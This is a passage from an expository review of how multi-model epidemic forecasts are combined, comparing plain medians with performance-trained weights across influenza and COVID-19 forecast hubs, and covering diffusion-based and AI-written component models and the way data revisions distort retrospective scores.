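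### Scores that change after the fact

The CDC keeps revising each week's percentage until after the season ends, and each revision can change which model appears to have done best. Suppose two models have equal weights, and model A gives a probability of 0.4 to 3.0% and 0.1 to 3.4%, while model B does the reverse. If the CDC first publishes 3.0%, A gets 0.8 of the credit and B gets 0.2. If it later revises the figure to 3.4%, the split reverses. Weights that are updated weekly have to be based on these provisional scores.

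Bracher notes that supporters of the CDC's forgiving score cited its low sensitivity to revisions. In the example, the two values are within 0.5 points of each other, so the score would fully count the probabilities that the models gave them, both before and after the revision.

Revisions also make the forecasts themselves worse, because the models start from wrong numbers. Reich, Brooks and colleagues found that in some regions, reporting delays were strongly associated with lower accuracy. In 2017/18, the Network's forecasts of the peak week for Region 7, in the Midwest, suddenly became much less accurate just after the peak, when the CDC revised the figures for the surrounding weeks. Ray and Reich used only final data, so their test doesn't show how well their weights would perform with provisional figures.

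### Why training worked for influenza

The Network had forecasts from the same 21 models for all seven training seasons, and it discouraged teams from adjusting a model to suit particular years. A model's past scores therefore came from the same model that would make the next forecast. Those scores would have been a much poorer guide to future accuracy if teams had rebuilt their models every few months or skipped the difficult weeks.

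The teams also forecast the same surveillance series, which goes back to 1997/98, and influenza epidemics follow a broadly similar course each winter. Seven seasons of 33 weeks in 11 areas provide about 2,500 weekly values. Values from neighbouring weeks and regions are closely related, so they amount to far fewer than 2,500 independent tests, but they were enough to estimate a few dozen weights shared by all the areas. Wanders and Wood had similarly benefited from learning weights for whole regions instead of single grid points.

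Reich and colleagues warned that their approach would be more limited in a new pandemic, when forecasters might have neither a record of the models' past performance nor reliable current data. They suggested weights that adapt during the epidemic, although these also need accurate reporting. They noted that forecasters could still use a simple average.

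## COVID-19 cases and deaths: trained weights against a plain median

The forecasters who learned weights for influenza had seven seasons of results from the same 21 models, but no model had a track record when COVID-19 arrived, and the epidemic changed with every new variant and restriction. In April 2020, the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts in a standard format from any team that submitted them. By May 2022, it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

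### Changing teams and changing data

Every Monday the Hub combined the teams' latest forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead for each state, several territories and the whole country. It added forecasts of weekly cases in July 2020. Teams supplied 23 quantiles for deaths and seven for cases. The CDC based its public forecasts on the combined forecasts.

The number of models forecasting deaths grew from four in spring 2020 to an average of 41 a week in 2021. Some teams changed their models, and many did not submit forecasts for every week or location. Ray and colleagues, who ran the Hub's experiments with weights, found that some models went from among the best to among the worst within a few weeks.

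The data also changed. The Hub calculated each week's deaths by subtracting one Saturday's cumulative total from the next Saturday's. If a state added 500 old deaths to its total, they all counted toward that week until someone moved them to the right dates. If a state narrowed its definition of a COVID-19 death, the weekly count could be negative.

### The record of equal weights for deaths

The Hub began with equal weights and kept them for deaths until November 2021. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 79 weeks of the death forecasts, from April 2020 to October 2021, in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. The table compares the combination with four of the other 27 models. Both kinds of error are relative to the baseline that repeats last week's number.

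| Forecast | Relative WIS | Relative error of the central forecast | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 0.66 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 0.67 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 0.70 | 86% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 1.21 | 31% |

The ensemble barely beat the best single model, but nobody knew in April 2020 which model that would be, and nine of the 26 single models compared with the baseline failed to beat it. The ensemble was also the only model to beat the baseline in every location. It made the best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than 75% of the time.

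The ensemble did worst when the epidemic was changing fastest. Like most models, it forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes. In one week of December 2020, 15 of 26 models had better four-week-ahead forecasts than the ensemble.

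### Why the Hub chose a median

Until July 2020 the Hub averaged the models' values at each quantile, and its staff removed forecasts that looked wrong. It then switched to the median, which made the manual checks unnecessary.

In a 2021 blog post for the International Institute of Forecasters, Ray, Brooks and colleagues describe a case from Ohio that shows the median's advantage. In February 2021 the state reported a large batch of earlier deaths in a single week. About a third of the forecasts submitted the following Monday treated the spike as a real surge and predicted far more deaths than Ohio had ever recorded. The median forecast remained reasonable, but a weighted mean did not, even though it gave these models little weight.

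Suppose 10 of 30 models make absurdly high forecasts. The median then lies between the 15th and 16th lowest values, which both come from the 20 sound models. It is somewhat too high, since the sound models' own median lies between the 10th and 11th values, but it is still plausible. In a weighted mean, a single model with a weight of 0.02 and a forecast of 50,000 deaths adds 1,000 deaths to the combined forecast.

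A drawback of the median is that it ignores a lone model even when that model is right. Ray and colleagues make a similar point about screening out extreme forecasts. When an epidemic grows exponentially, the one or two models that correctly predict this growth can look faulty.

Ohio also shows why researchers must test weights on the data as first reported. On the Monday after the spike, a sound forecast for the previous week looked much too low, and this would have distorted any weights based on that week's scores. A week later Ohio had moved the deaths to their proper dates, so a researcher who trained weights on the corrected series would miss the problem. Ray and colleagues therefore trained every combination on the figures available at the time and used later figures only for the final scoring.

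### Turning scores into weights

To train a combination, Ray and colleagues computed each model's relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks and kept the ten models with the lowest scores. They then gave each model a weight proportional to

exp(−θ × relative WIS),

and rescaled the weights to add up to one. The number θ sets how strongly the weights favor the better models. Here are the weights for three models:

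| Relative WIS | θ = 0 | θ = 3 | θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

This weighting has the same form as the exponential weights for global temperature, but it uses only the previous 12 weeks, and θ changes over time. Each week the researchers tried a range of values for θ and kept the one that would have given the combination its best score over those 12 weeks. They used the same θ for every state and for all forecasts from one to four weeks ahead, so they had only one number to fit.

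They had also tried more elaborate schemes, such as separate weights for different quantiles or different numbers of weeks ahead, and weights chosen directly to minimize the combination's WIS. None performed substantially better, and the directly fitted weights were more sensitive to choices such as the length of the training period.

Forecasters can use the weights in a mean or a median. To find a weighted median, they sort the models' values and add up the weights from the lowest value until the total reaches one half. The value at that point is the median. If models with weights of 0.26, 0.11 and 0.64 forecast 100, 120 and 400 deaths, the weighted median is 400, while the plain median is 120. The result therefore depends almost entirely on any model with more than half the weight, although the Hub's software reduces this effect slightly by interpolating between values. The weighted median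 is robust to faulty forecasts only if they come from models with little weight.

### Ten months with the methods fixed

Ray and colleagues developed these methods on forecasts from July 2020 to April 2021, a period in which the trained combinations beat the plain median for both cases and deaths. Those results alone would have been a good argument for using weights for both.

The researchers fixed their choices on May 3, 2021 and scored the same methods on new forecasts until March 14, 2022. Training still improved the death forecasts, and the weighted median beat the plain median in nearly every week. But training now made the case forecasts worse. The weighted median's average WIS was about 2,400 cases higher than the plain median's, and the weighted mean's was about 2,000 higher.

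The researchers attribute the difference mainly to what modellers can know in advance. Deaths follow cases by several weeks, so a rise or fall in reported cases signals a coming turn in deaths. The models with the best records for deaths used case data and often predicted the turn. Two of them, UMass-MechBayes and Karlen-pypm, were accurate for long periods, so the weights could reflect a stable difference in accuracy.

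Cases have no comparable early signal. The models with the best records often just extended the recent trend, which works well in most weeks but badly at a peak. Training therefore favored models that would overshoot at peaks. Ray and colleagues had already reported an example in their 2021 post. In Oklahoma in January 2021, two models together held about 80% of the weight, and the trained forecast of cases kept rising at the peak.

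### Delta and Omicron

For many months, the trained combination for cases relied on LNQ-ens1, a strong model. After that model's team stopped contributing in June 2021, the weight shifted to Karlen-pypm, which was less steady for cases than for deaths.

In July 2021 the Delta variant began to spread quickly, and Karlen-pypm was the only model in the Hub to forecast rapid growth. It had the best relative WIS by a wide margin, and its weight in the trained combination grew. When the wave began to wane, Karlen-pypm still forecast growth, and within a few weeks its score went from best to worst. The plain median had missed the start of the wave, but the trained combination gave a high weight to Karlen-pypm when its forecasts failed.

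The same thing happened with another model, JHUAPL-Bucky, in the Omicron wave of January 2022. It was one of the few models to forecast the steep rise, so its weight increased, but its forecasts were then too high near the peak.

The weights were late because a four-week-ahead forecast cannot be scored for four weeks, and a 12-week record also includes results from the previous stage of the epidemic. To see how much harm a delay can do, suppose model A has a relative WIS of 0.5 while cases rise and 1.5 while they fall, and model B always has 1.0. Assume the combination's score is the weighted average of the models' scores (a weighted mean of quantiles never scores worse than this), and set θ to 3.

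| | Rising | Falling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal weights | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Weights earned in the previous phase | 0.91 | 1.41 | 1.16 |
| Weights suited to the current phase | 0.59 | 1.09 | 0.84 |

If the weights always lag by one phase, model A gets 82% of the weight when it is bad and 18% when it is good, and the combination does worse than equal weights. Weighting models by past performance helps only if a model's skill lasts longer than the delay.

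For COVID-19 cases, trained weights often did not beat a plain median. Ray and colleagues worked out afterwards which weights would have been best each week, and found that one week's best weights were only weakly related to the next week's. Forecasts made with these weights were better than those from any real combination, so weighting could in principle have helped, but past scores were a poor guide to the right weights.

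### The Hub's changes of method

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub lists most of the changes to its official forecasts. Ray and colleagues add the limit on weights.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | Mean of all eligible models |
| July 2020 | Median of all eligible models |
| September 2021 | Case forecasts only one week ahead |
| November 2021 | Weighted median of the ten best models for deaths |
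| January 2022 | No model gets more than 0.3 of the weight |
| February 2023 | Case forecasts end |
| March 2023 | Death forecasts end |

After the Delta wave had begun, the Hub limited its case forecasts to one week ahead because longer-range ones were unreliable. It had better evidence for using trained weights to forecast deaths, but waited to adopt them until that evidence included several months of forecasts made with the method already fixed. Ray and colleagues explain that an occasional very bad forecast can damage public trust more than a slightly better average score can restore it.

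Ray and colleagues tried limiting the weights because some models had received very large ones in the trained case forecasts. They recomputed all the trained forecasts up to January 3, 2022, with maximum weights from 0.1 to 1. A limit of 0.1, which gives ten models equal weights, improved neither the case forecasts nor the death forecasts. For cases, limits of 0.2 or 0.3 greatly improved the average score, almost entirely around the peaks. For deaths, a limit of 0.3 or more changed little, because usually no model had that much weight. Under a limit of 0.3, no single model can determine the weighted median.

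The researchers urge caution about this result because they devised the limit after seeing how the trained forecasts had performed, and tested it on the same weeks. The limit is still a sensible precaution, since it reduces accuracy only slightly when one model is best. It resembles the adjustment towards equal weights that improved the weekly influenza weights.

### Other tests on American deaths

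Taylor and Taylor (2022), in *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, used the Hub's data to test a gentler rule, which weights each model in inverse proportion to its past interval score. Scores of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, for example, give weights of 0.45, 0.31 and 0.24. In a second version, they raised the inverse scores to a power fitted separately for each location, which could make the weights more or less uneven. They used the weights to average the models' forecasts. The table gives their results for weekly deaths over 74 weeks in the 50 states, Washington, D.C., and the whole country.

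| Method | Average WIS | WIS, gain over the mean | 95% interval, gain over the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 55.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 51.6 | 6.6% | 8.3% |
| Inverse score | 53.3 | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Inverse score with a fitted power | 50.0 | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| Best model so far | 62.0 | −19.7% | −20.1% |

The fitted version has the best average WIS, but its percentage gain is smaller than the median's, evidently because small states have more influence on the percentages, while places with many deaths dominate the average. Nearly all of the fitted version's lead over the median comes from the national total, where it scored 833 and the median scored 914. Averaged over 52 locations, that difference of 81 adds about 1.6 to the gap between their average scores, which were 50.0 and 51.6. Across the states, the median was about as good as the fitted version.

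The case for weights is stronger for the 95% intervals, where the simple inverse-score rule did best. Using only the model with the best record in each place was about 20% worse than the plain mean.

Taylor and Taylor had favored weighting more strongly in an earlier study of cumulative deaths up to January 2021. With a longer record and a different set of models, the result for cumulative deaths reversed. The median's WIS was 43% better than the mean's, while the weighted methods were only about 23% better. The later data contained more wildly wrong forecasts, which can distort a weighted mean as well as a plain one. Taylor and Taylor also used death counts as they stood in January 2022, so their weights benefited from corrections that no forecaster had at the time. Ray and colleagues' test is better evidence that weights help for deaths, because they used a weighted median and the original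 data.

Weighting performs better with a different scoring method. Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, borrowed a technique for combining the judgments of human experts. They scored how well each model's stated probabilities matched the outcomes in a state, multiplied that score by a measure of how narrow the model's forecasts were, and used the product as the model's weight in a linear pool. The first score counts for much more than the second, so narrow forecasts can't make up for probabilities that don't match the outcomes.

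Colonna and colleagues then applied a statistical test to each combination's probabilities for deaths four weeks ahead in 2021, in 49 states. The test rejected the Hub's ensemble, which was a plain median for most of that year, in 12 states, an equally weighted pool in nearly three-quarters of the 49, and the weighted pool in none. But the median gave narrower forecasts, and in the typical state it scored better on a measure that combines narrowness with how well the probabilities matched outcomes, 0.32 against 0.21. The researchers calculated each state's weights from the same weeks they used to test the pool, so the lack of rejections shows how well the weights can fit 2021 but doesn't estimate how they would have done in 2022.

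### The European hub

A sister project, the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, began in March 2021 and covered 32 countries. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) analyzed its first year in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*. Like the American Hub, the European Hub first combined forecasts with a mean, then switched to a median after a few extreme forecasts had made the combined forecast's ranges enormously wide.

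The researchers later compared plain combinations with ones that used inverse-score weights. The table gives each combination's score relative to the baseline.

| | Plain mean | Weighted mean | Plain median | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 1 week ahead | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Cases, 2 weeks | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Cases, 3 weeks | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Cases, 4 weeks | 1.12 | 1.07 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
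| Deaths, 1 week ahead | 1.81 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Deaths, 2 weeks | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Deaths, 3 weeks | 1.17 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Deaths, 4 weeks | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Weighting improved the mean for deaths, presumably by reducing the influence of models that had produced absurd forecasts. The plain median limited the effect of those forecasts without any training, and weighting it never helped. At three and four weeks ahead, the weighted median was worse than the plain median for both cases and deaths.

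Ray and colleagues also tested their methods on the European data from May 2021 to March 2022, and the plain median beat the trained combinations for both cases and deaths. They suspected that missing forecasts were the cause. In the United States nearly every model covered all 50 states, but about half of the European models covered only a few countries. Many countries therefore had forecasts from only a few of the ten models that the method picked as best overall. The researchers suggested weighting all the models instead, or learning weights separately for groups of countries with the same models.

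Sherratt and colleagues did not restrict the combination to ten models, and weighting still did no better than a plain median. This is some evidence that missing models were not the whole problem, but their weighting rule was milder, so the two tests aren't directly comparable.

In Europe, too, cases were much harder to forecast than deaths beyond the first week or two. The typical relative WIS of the hub's official ensemble worsened from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 four weeks ahead for cases, but only from 0.69 to 0.76 for deaths. Sherratt and colleagues point out that one COVID-19 infection typically leads to the next in less than a week. A four-week forecast of cases therefore covers several rounds of infection, and it holds only if people's behavior, the virus and the amount of testing stay much the same throughout. New variants broke that condition twice during the year studied.

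### Weights that depend on the phase of the epidemic

Weights that depend on whether cases are rising or falling could address the Delta problem. Ray and colleagues consider this the most promising direction for models with a long history.

In the two-model example above, weights suited to the current phase lower the average score from 1.00 to 0.84. If the forecaster gets the phase wrong, the score is 1.16, the same as for the lagging weights. Phase-based weights therefore beat equal weights here only if the forecaster identifies the phase correctly more than half the time.

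Weights based on the phase of the epidemic are likely to be wrong in the weeks that matter most. At the top of a wave, the latest reports still show cases rising, so a rule based on the recent trend would give the most weight to the model that predicted the rise. The trained combination made this mistake with Karlen-pypm. To avoid it, the rule would need some sign that growth is about to stop, which the case models lacked. Phase-based weights might improve death forecasts more, because cases provide such a sign for deaths.

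The other difficulty is that there are few examples to learn weights from. Ray and Reich trained their conditional weights on 14 influenza seasons, and even then the weights made forecasts more consistent but no more accurate on average. The COVID-19 record up to early 2022 has only a few national waves, with different variants and levels of immunity, and few models produced forecasts for all of them. State-level waves add examples, but those in neighbouring states often rose and fell together.

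A forecaster who tunes weights to turning points also needs to evaluate those weights on all the other weeks. Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring only the weeks when the trend changed can reward a model that always predicts dramatic changes.

### Bandit-style updating

Another proposal is to make the weights react faster. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* takes its rules from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts must balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying others that might be better. Applied to forecasts, such a rule favors the models that have done well recently but allows the others to regain weight if they improve.

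The researchers built ten simple models of daily cases in the United States and tested the rules on three waves between June 2020 and October 2021. They used training periods of 10 days or 30 to 80 days, and forecast up to 30 days ahead. This gave 12 combinations of wave, training design and forecast length. The table shows some of the average results.

| Method | Average WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals | Settings with a lower WIS than equal weights |
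|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit weights, one model drawn at random each time | 24,439 | 91% | 6 of 12 |
| Bandit weights, models averaged | 24,773 | 82% | 9 of 12 |
| Inverse-score weights | 24,915 | 76% | 6 of 12 |
| Best single model | 25,152 | 53% | 6 of 12 |
| Equal weights, models averaged | 25,381 | 76% | – |

The best bandit method improved on equal weights by 3.7% on average, but beat them in only half of the settings. An individual model had the lowest WIS in nine of the 12 settings, but the best model varied between settings.

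Most of the 3.7% improvement probably comes from how the method combines the models rather than from the weights. Drawing one model at random each time produces a linear pool, whereas the equal-weight benchmark averages the models' values and so has narrower ranges. One sensitivity test draws the models completely at random and learns nothing, which amounts to an equally weighted pool. Its average WIS was 24,642, or 2.9% better than the benchmark, so learning adds less than one percentage point. Other settings of the bandit rules did somewhat better, with a WIS as low as 23,850, but nobody could have picked those settings without seeing the results.

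The bandit rules are also an odd choice here, because they are designed for a gambler who sees only the payout of the machine he played, and a forecaster can score every model each day. The study's leading rule updates using only the one model it has drawn at each step, so it discards most of the available evidence. The exponential weights from online learning would use all of it.

The test was easier than real forecasting because the researchers used finalized case counts. The weights were therefore never tested on a week like Ohio's. The researchers scored each model on its fit to the training period, because the periods were too short for repeated trial forecasts, but a close fit to the last ten days is weak evidence that a model will predict a coming peak. They also left out the Hub's own models and its median, so the results do not show whether bandit weights would have beaten the forecast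 the CDC used.

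## Hospital admissions since 2022: the same test repeated

Trained weights had improved the American forecasts of COVID-19 deaths and harmed the forecasts of cases. Influenza forecasts have since tested the same rule again. The CDC skipped FluSight in 2020/21, when there was little influenza, and brought it back a year later with a new target, the number of people admitted to hospital each week with laboratory-confirmed influenza. Teams now forecast this number for the country and each state, for the current week and the next three. Before the pandemic the CDC had adopted a pool with weights trained on earlier seasons, but it combines the new forecasts with a plain median.

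### Six trained versions over three seasons

Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, tested whether weighting the models would have produced better forecasts. They took the forecasts that teams submitted live in 2022/23, 2023/24 and 2024/25 and applied the rule that Ray and colleagues devised for COVID-19, including the limit of 0.3 on any model's weight. They based the weights on each model's scores over the previous two, four or six weeks, and used each set of weights in both a median and a mean, which gave six trained versions. They fitted the weights separately for the states and for the national total, which more teams forecast.

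The table gives each version's WIS divided by that of the plain median, so the weights helped wherever the figure is below 1. (The published table labels two national rows for 2023/24 as the two-week median, but the text shows that the 0.99 belongs to the two-week mean.)

| Trained version | National, 2022/23 | National, 2023/24 | National, 2024/25 | States, 2022/23 | States, 2023/24 | States, 2024/25 |
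|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

In 2022/23 the national weighted means did worse than the baseline that repeats last week's number, which scored 1.43. The four-week mean's central forecast missed by 5,340 admissions on average, compared with 3,931 for the plain median, but its WIS was 9,145. The WIS can exceed the error of the central forecast only if other quantiles are much further from the outcome, so a few models had probably set their upper quantiles extremely high. The limit of 0.3 doesn't stop such models from spoiling the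 weighted mean, since in Ohio even models with little weight had done so.

Two years later, in the 2024/25 season, the means did best. The season had two peaks, and at its height hospitals admitted more than 50,000 influenza patients a week, compared with fewer than 30,000 in either of the previous two seasons. While admissions were rising, the two-week mean predicted more of them than the plain median did and was closer to the actual number. The plain median was probably too low because extreme forecasts have little effect on it.

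### Choosing the winner afterwards

In every season, at least one trained version beat the plain median, both for the country and for the states. But a forecaster has to choose a version before the season starts, and the previous season's best version was a poor guide. The best national version in 2022/23 was the four-week median, with a WIS of 2,502 against 2,503 for the six-week median. In 2023/24 the four-week median was the worst of the six versions and the six-week median was the best. The six-week median then came last in 2024/25. For the states, the six-week mean went from first in 2023/24 to last in 2024/25.

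If none of the six versions is really better or worse than the plain median, each has an even chance of beating it in a given season. If their results were also independent, at least one would beat it in 98% of seasons. The versions share models and data, which lowers that figure, but finding afterwards that one version beat the median is still weak evidence for weighting.

The two-week versions beat the plain median for the states in all three seasons, by 11% to 13% in the first and 2% to 4% in the other two. Frutos and colleagues write that no specific version was consistently better, which is true of the national forecasts but not of the state forecasts. However, a version with an even chance of beating the median each season would do so in all three seasons one time in eight, so two such results out of six are not very surprising.

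Coverage supports the weights more strongly. In all 18 comparisons for the states, coverage of the trained version's 95% intervals was closer to 95% than the plain median's. In 2022/23, for example, the plain median's intervals contained 81% of outcomes and the six-week weighted median's contained 88%. But part of this gain may come from the choice of models. The trained versions used only models that had forecast every week of the training window, which left between four and nine models for the states in 2022/23. The CDC's own median has no such requirement.

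Frutos and colleagues suggest that short windows may suit changeable seasons and long windows steadier ones. That is plausible, but nobody knows in October which kind is coming. The team favors keeping the plain median until one trained version outperforms it more consistently. They also propose testing weights that start equal and shift gradually, as McAndrew and Reich's did.

### Why recent scores were a poor guide

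A model's good record can quickly become misleading. Redman and Mullany (2026), in *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, describe a model that they ran live for FluSight in 2024/25. It learned from a short stretch of recent data and projected the pattern forward. For the first five weeks, while admissions rose, it beat both the baseline and Carnegie Mellon's model, historically one of the best. It forecast far too many admissions from early January to late February, then did well again in March. Over the whole season, its average WIS for the states was 191, worse than the baseline's 163.

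A forecaster setting weights in the first week of January would have given this model more weight just before it failed. A two-week window would have reduced its weight sooner than a six-week one, but would also have been slow to restore it in March. The COVID-19 forecasters had the same problem with Karlen-pypm during the Delta wave.

Frutos and colleagues could not use older scores to set the weights because the set of models changed every year. The trained versions drew on 26 models in the first season and 37 in the third. The weights therefore started afresh each autumn, and there was nothing to test until six weeks of forecasts had accumulated, which in 2022/23 was about a week before the national peak. The FluSight Network, by contrast, had forecasts from the same 21 models for seven seasons.

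A team's experience may remain a useful guide to accuracy for longer than a model's score does. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, found that teams with more years in the challenge tended to forecast more accurately, significantly so in four of the ten seasons they studied. They also found that no type of model, such as statistical or machine learning, was consistently best.

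### How the plain median ranked

*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) ranks the CDC's live combination second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23. Only six of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season, and 12 of 18 did in the second. According to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the median combination beat 27 of 28 models in 2023–24, losing only to UMass-flusion, which combined several sources of influenza data. It also beat the baseline in every state, and its relative WIS varied less from state to state than any other model's. The combination's 50% interval missed the rise in November 2023 and the fall in January 2024, a familiar weakness.

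The ranking depends a good deal on the score. For 2023/24 the CDC took logarithms of the forecasts and the outcomes before computing the WIS, so that the score measures proportional errors. A forecast of half the true number then has an error of 0.69 whether the true number is 20 or 2,000. On the original scale, the errors would be 10 and 1,000.

The median looks less impressive on that original scale. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lemaitre and Lessler, 2026) ranks it eighth of 33 in 2023/24 and 20th of 43 in 2024/25, counting a retrospective entry of the paper's own in each season. The Carnegie Mellon Delphi Group's *season summary 2025* gives it an average WIS of 140.8, about 9% above the 128.6 of the best model, PSI-PROF. Hines and colleagues, who scored the admission forecasts on a log scale, still place it among the top forecasts in every season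 up to 2024/25. Both kinds of score are reasonable, since a small state's health department would care more about proportional errors, while a national planner worried about running out of beds would care more about the total number of patients the forecast missed.

### An image generator as a component model

Lemaitre and Lessler's own model, Influpaint, is a diffusion model, the kind of AI system that creates images by removing random noise step by step. They treat an influenza season as a picture, with weeks along one side, places along the other, and brightness showing the number of admissions. To make a forecast, they fix the part of the picture that has already been observed, and the model fills in the rest. Repeating this 512 times gives a range of possible seasons.

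Such models need many examples, but the researchers had only 20 from real surveillance. They added 1,240 simulated examples and repeated the real ones until those made up 30% of the training set. Training on the real examples alone raised the total WIS by 9%, and training on the simulated ones alone raised it by 12%.

The table separates Influpaint's live results from its later ones. The live ranks exclude the CDC's combinations.

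| Season | Live, error of central forecast | Live, relative WIS | Retrospective, total WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | 9th of 17 | 10th of 17 | – |
| 2023/24 | 24th of 27 | 20th of 27 | 5th of 33 |
| 2024/25 | 1st of 36 | 11th of 36 | 8th of 43 |

The live improvement is real, but the first-place ranking overstates it. Influpaint also ranked first on average WIS that season, but only 11th on relative WIS. Teams qualified for the ranking if they submitted at least 70% of the weekly forecasts, so a plain average can favor a team that missed difficult weeks. The model was also badly overconfident, since its 90% intervals contained only 53% of outcomes.

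The retrospective ranks come from an improved version of the model, but that version used final admission figures for the weeks before each forecast, which teams forecasting in real time did not have. The researchers say this biases the comparison. They also compared training sets on the same two seasons, so the chosen mix may suit those seasons unusually well.

### Component models written by AI

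Final figures mattered even more in a prominent test of COVID-19 forecasts. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe a Google system in which a language model writes a forecasting program, runs it and receives its score. A search procedure then chooses which earlier program the model should try to improve. For each forecasting period in 2024/25, the researchers used the preceding six weeks to develop and select a program. The system's forecasts of hospital admissions had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the hub's combination, an improvement of 11%.

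They also had the system recreate eight of the hub's models from short descriptions and merge pairs of them into hybrids. Of the 26 hybrids, 11 beat both of the models they combined. In all, 14 AI-written strategies beat the hub's combination, but that comparison covered only three weeks of forecasts.

This work was retrospective and used data as they stood on May 1, 2025. *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting*, a September 2025 post from the University of Virginia, warned that models with strong results on past data had often failed in real-time use, partly because health authorities later correct their reports. If a hospital system first reported 60 admissions and later corrected the figure to 100, the hub's teams would have had to base their forecasts on 60, while Google's program could have used 100.

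Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, measured the effect by grouping Google's forecasts according to how much the authorities later revised the last figure available when the hub's teams made their forecasts.

| Later change in the last figure | Google's WIS divided by the hub's |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.95 |
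| 10% to 25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

Where revisions hardly changed the figures, the two forecasts were equally good. Nine of the 1,430 state-week combinations accounted for 20% of the reported advantage. Bracher and Funk conclude that the revisions explain virtually all of the advantage. The comparison between hybrids and their parent models is fairer, because both had the same revised data. Scores from a test in which only some models had the revised data would be a bad basis for weights, since they would favor those models.

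Google then competed live in the 2025/26 season. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a combination of AI-written models consistently matched or beat the CDC hubs' combinations for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which causes serious chest infections in infants and older people. Bracher and Funk, who had rejected the earlier result, call the live performance convincing and say that the entry topped the rankings for all three diseases. Google Research (2026) says that RSV has no public leaderboard and that its RSV claim rests on internal analyses. Nicholas Reich, who runs the influenza and COVID-19 leaderboards, is a consultant on the project and a co-author of the paper.

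Between the two tests, Google switched from selecting a single model to combining several. Selecting the model with the best score over the last six weeks is the most extreme form of trained weighting, and it has the weakness seen in Redman and Mullany's model. Google also revised other parts of the system, so the live results do not show how much of the improvement came from this change.

The hubs have added these new models as component models. A CDC (2026) chart of influenza forecasts for the end of May lists Influpaint and Google's entry beside more conventional models. CDC's *flu forecasting* page (2026) also includes forecasts of the share of emergency department visits due to influenza. For COVID-19, the CDC offers combined forecasts of admissions and emergency visits. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that a hub for metropolitan areas was in development in 2025.

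That paper also argues for combining models whose errors differ. The AI-written models may make errors too similar to those of the hub's existing models. In the retrospective work, the most successful hybrids borrowed heavily from two of those existing models, one based on past seasons and one on recent trends. If the live models share those two models' errors, adding them will improve the hub's median by less than their own scores suggest.

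## Long-range COVID-19 projections: combining models under stated scenarios

Short-range forecasts of cases, deaths and hospital admissions cover up to four weeks, but officials deciding in June whom to vaccinate in the autumn need projections that extend much further. Over six months or a year, an epidemic depends on things that nobody can forecast well, such as which variants appear and how many people get vaccinated. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, therefore tells every modeling team what to assume about these things and asks them to project what would follow.

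*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the Hub's first 16 rounds, from February 2021 to November 2022. The Hub published all but two of them, a practice round and one that the Omicron variant made obsolete before its release. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next 12 to 52 weeks, for the country and the states. Most of the models simulated how infection spreads through a population. The Hub combined their projections with equal weights.

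### One round of scenarios

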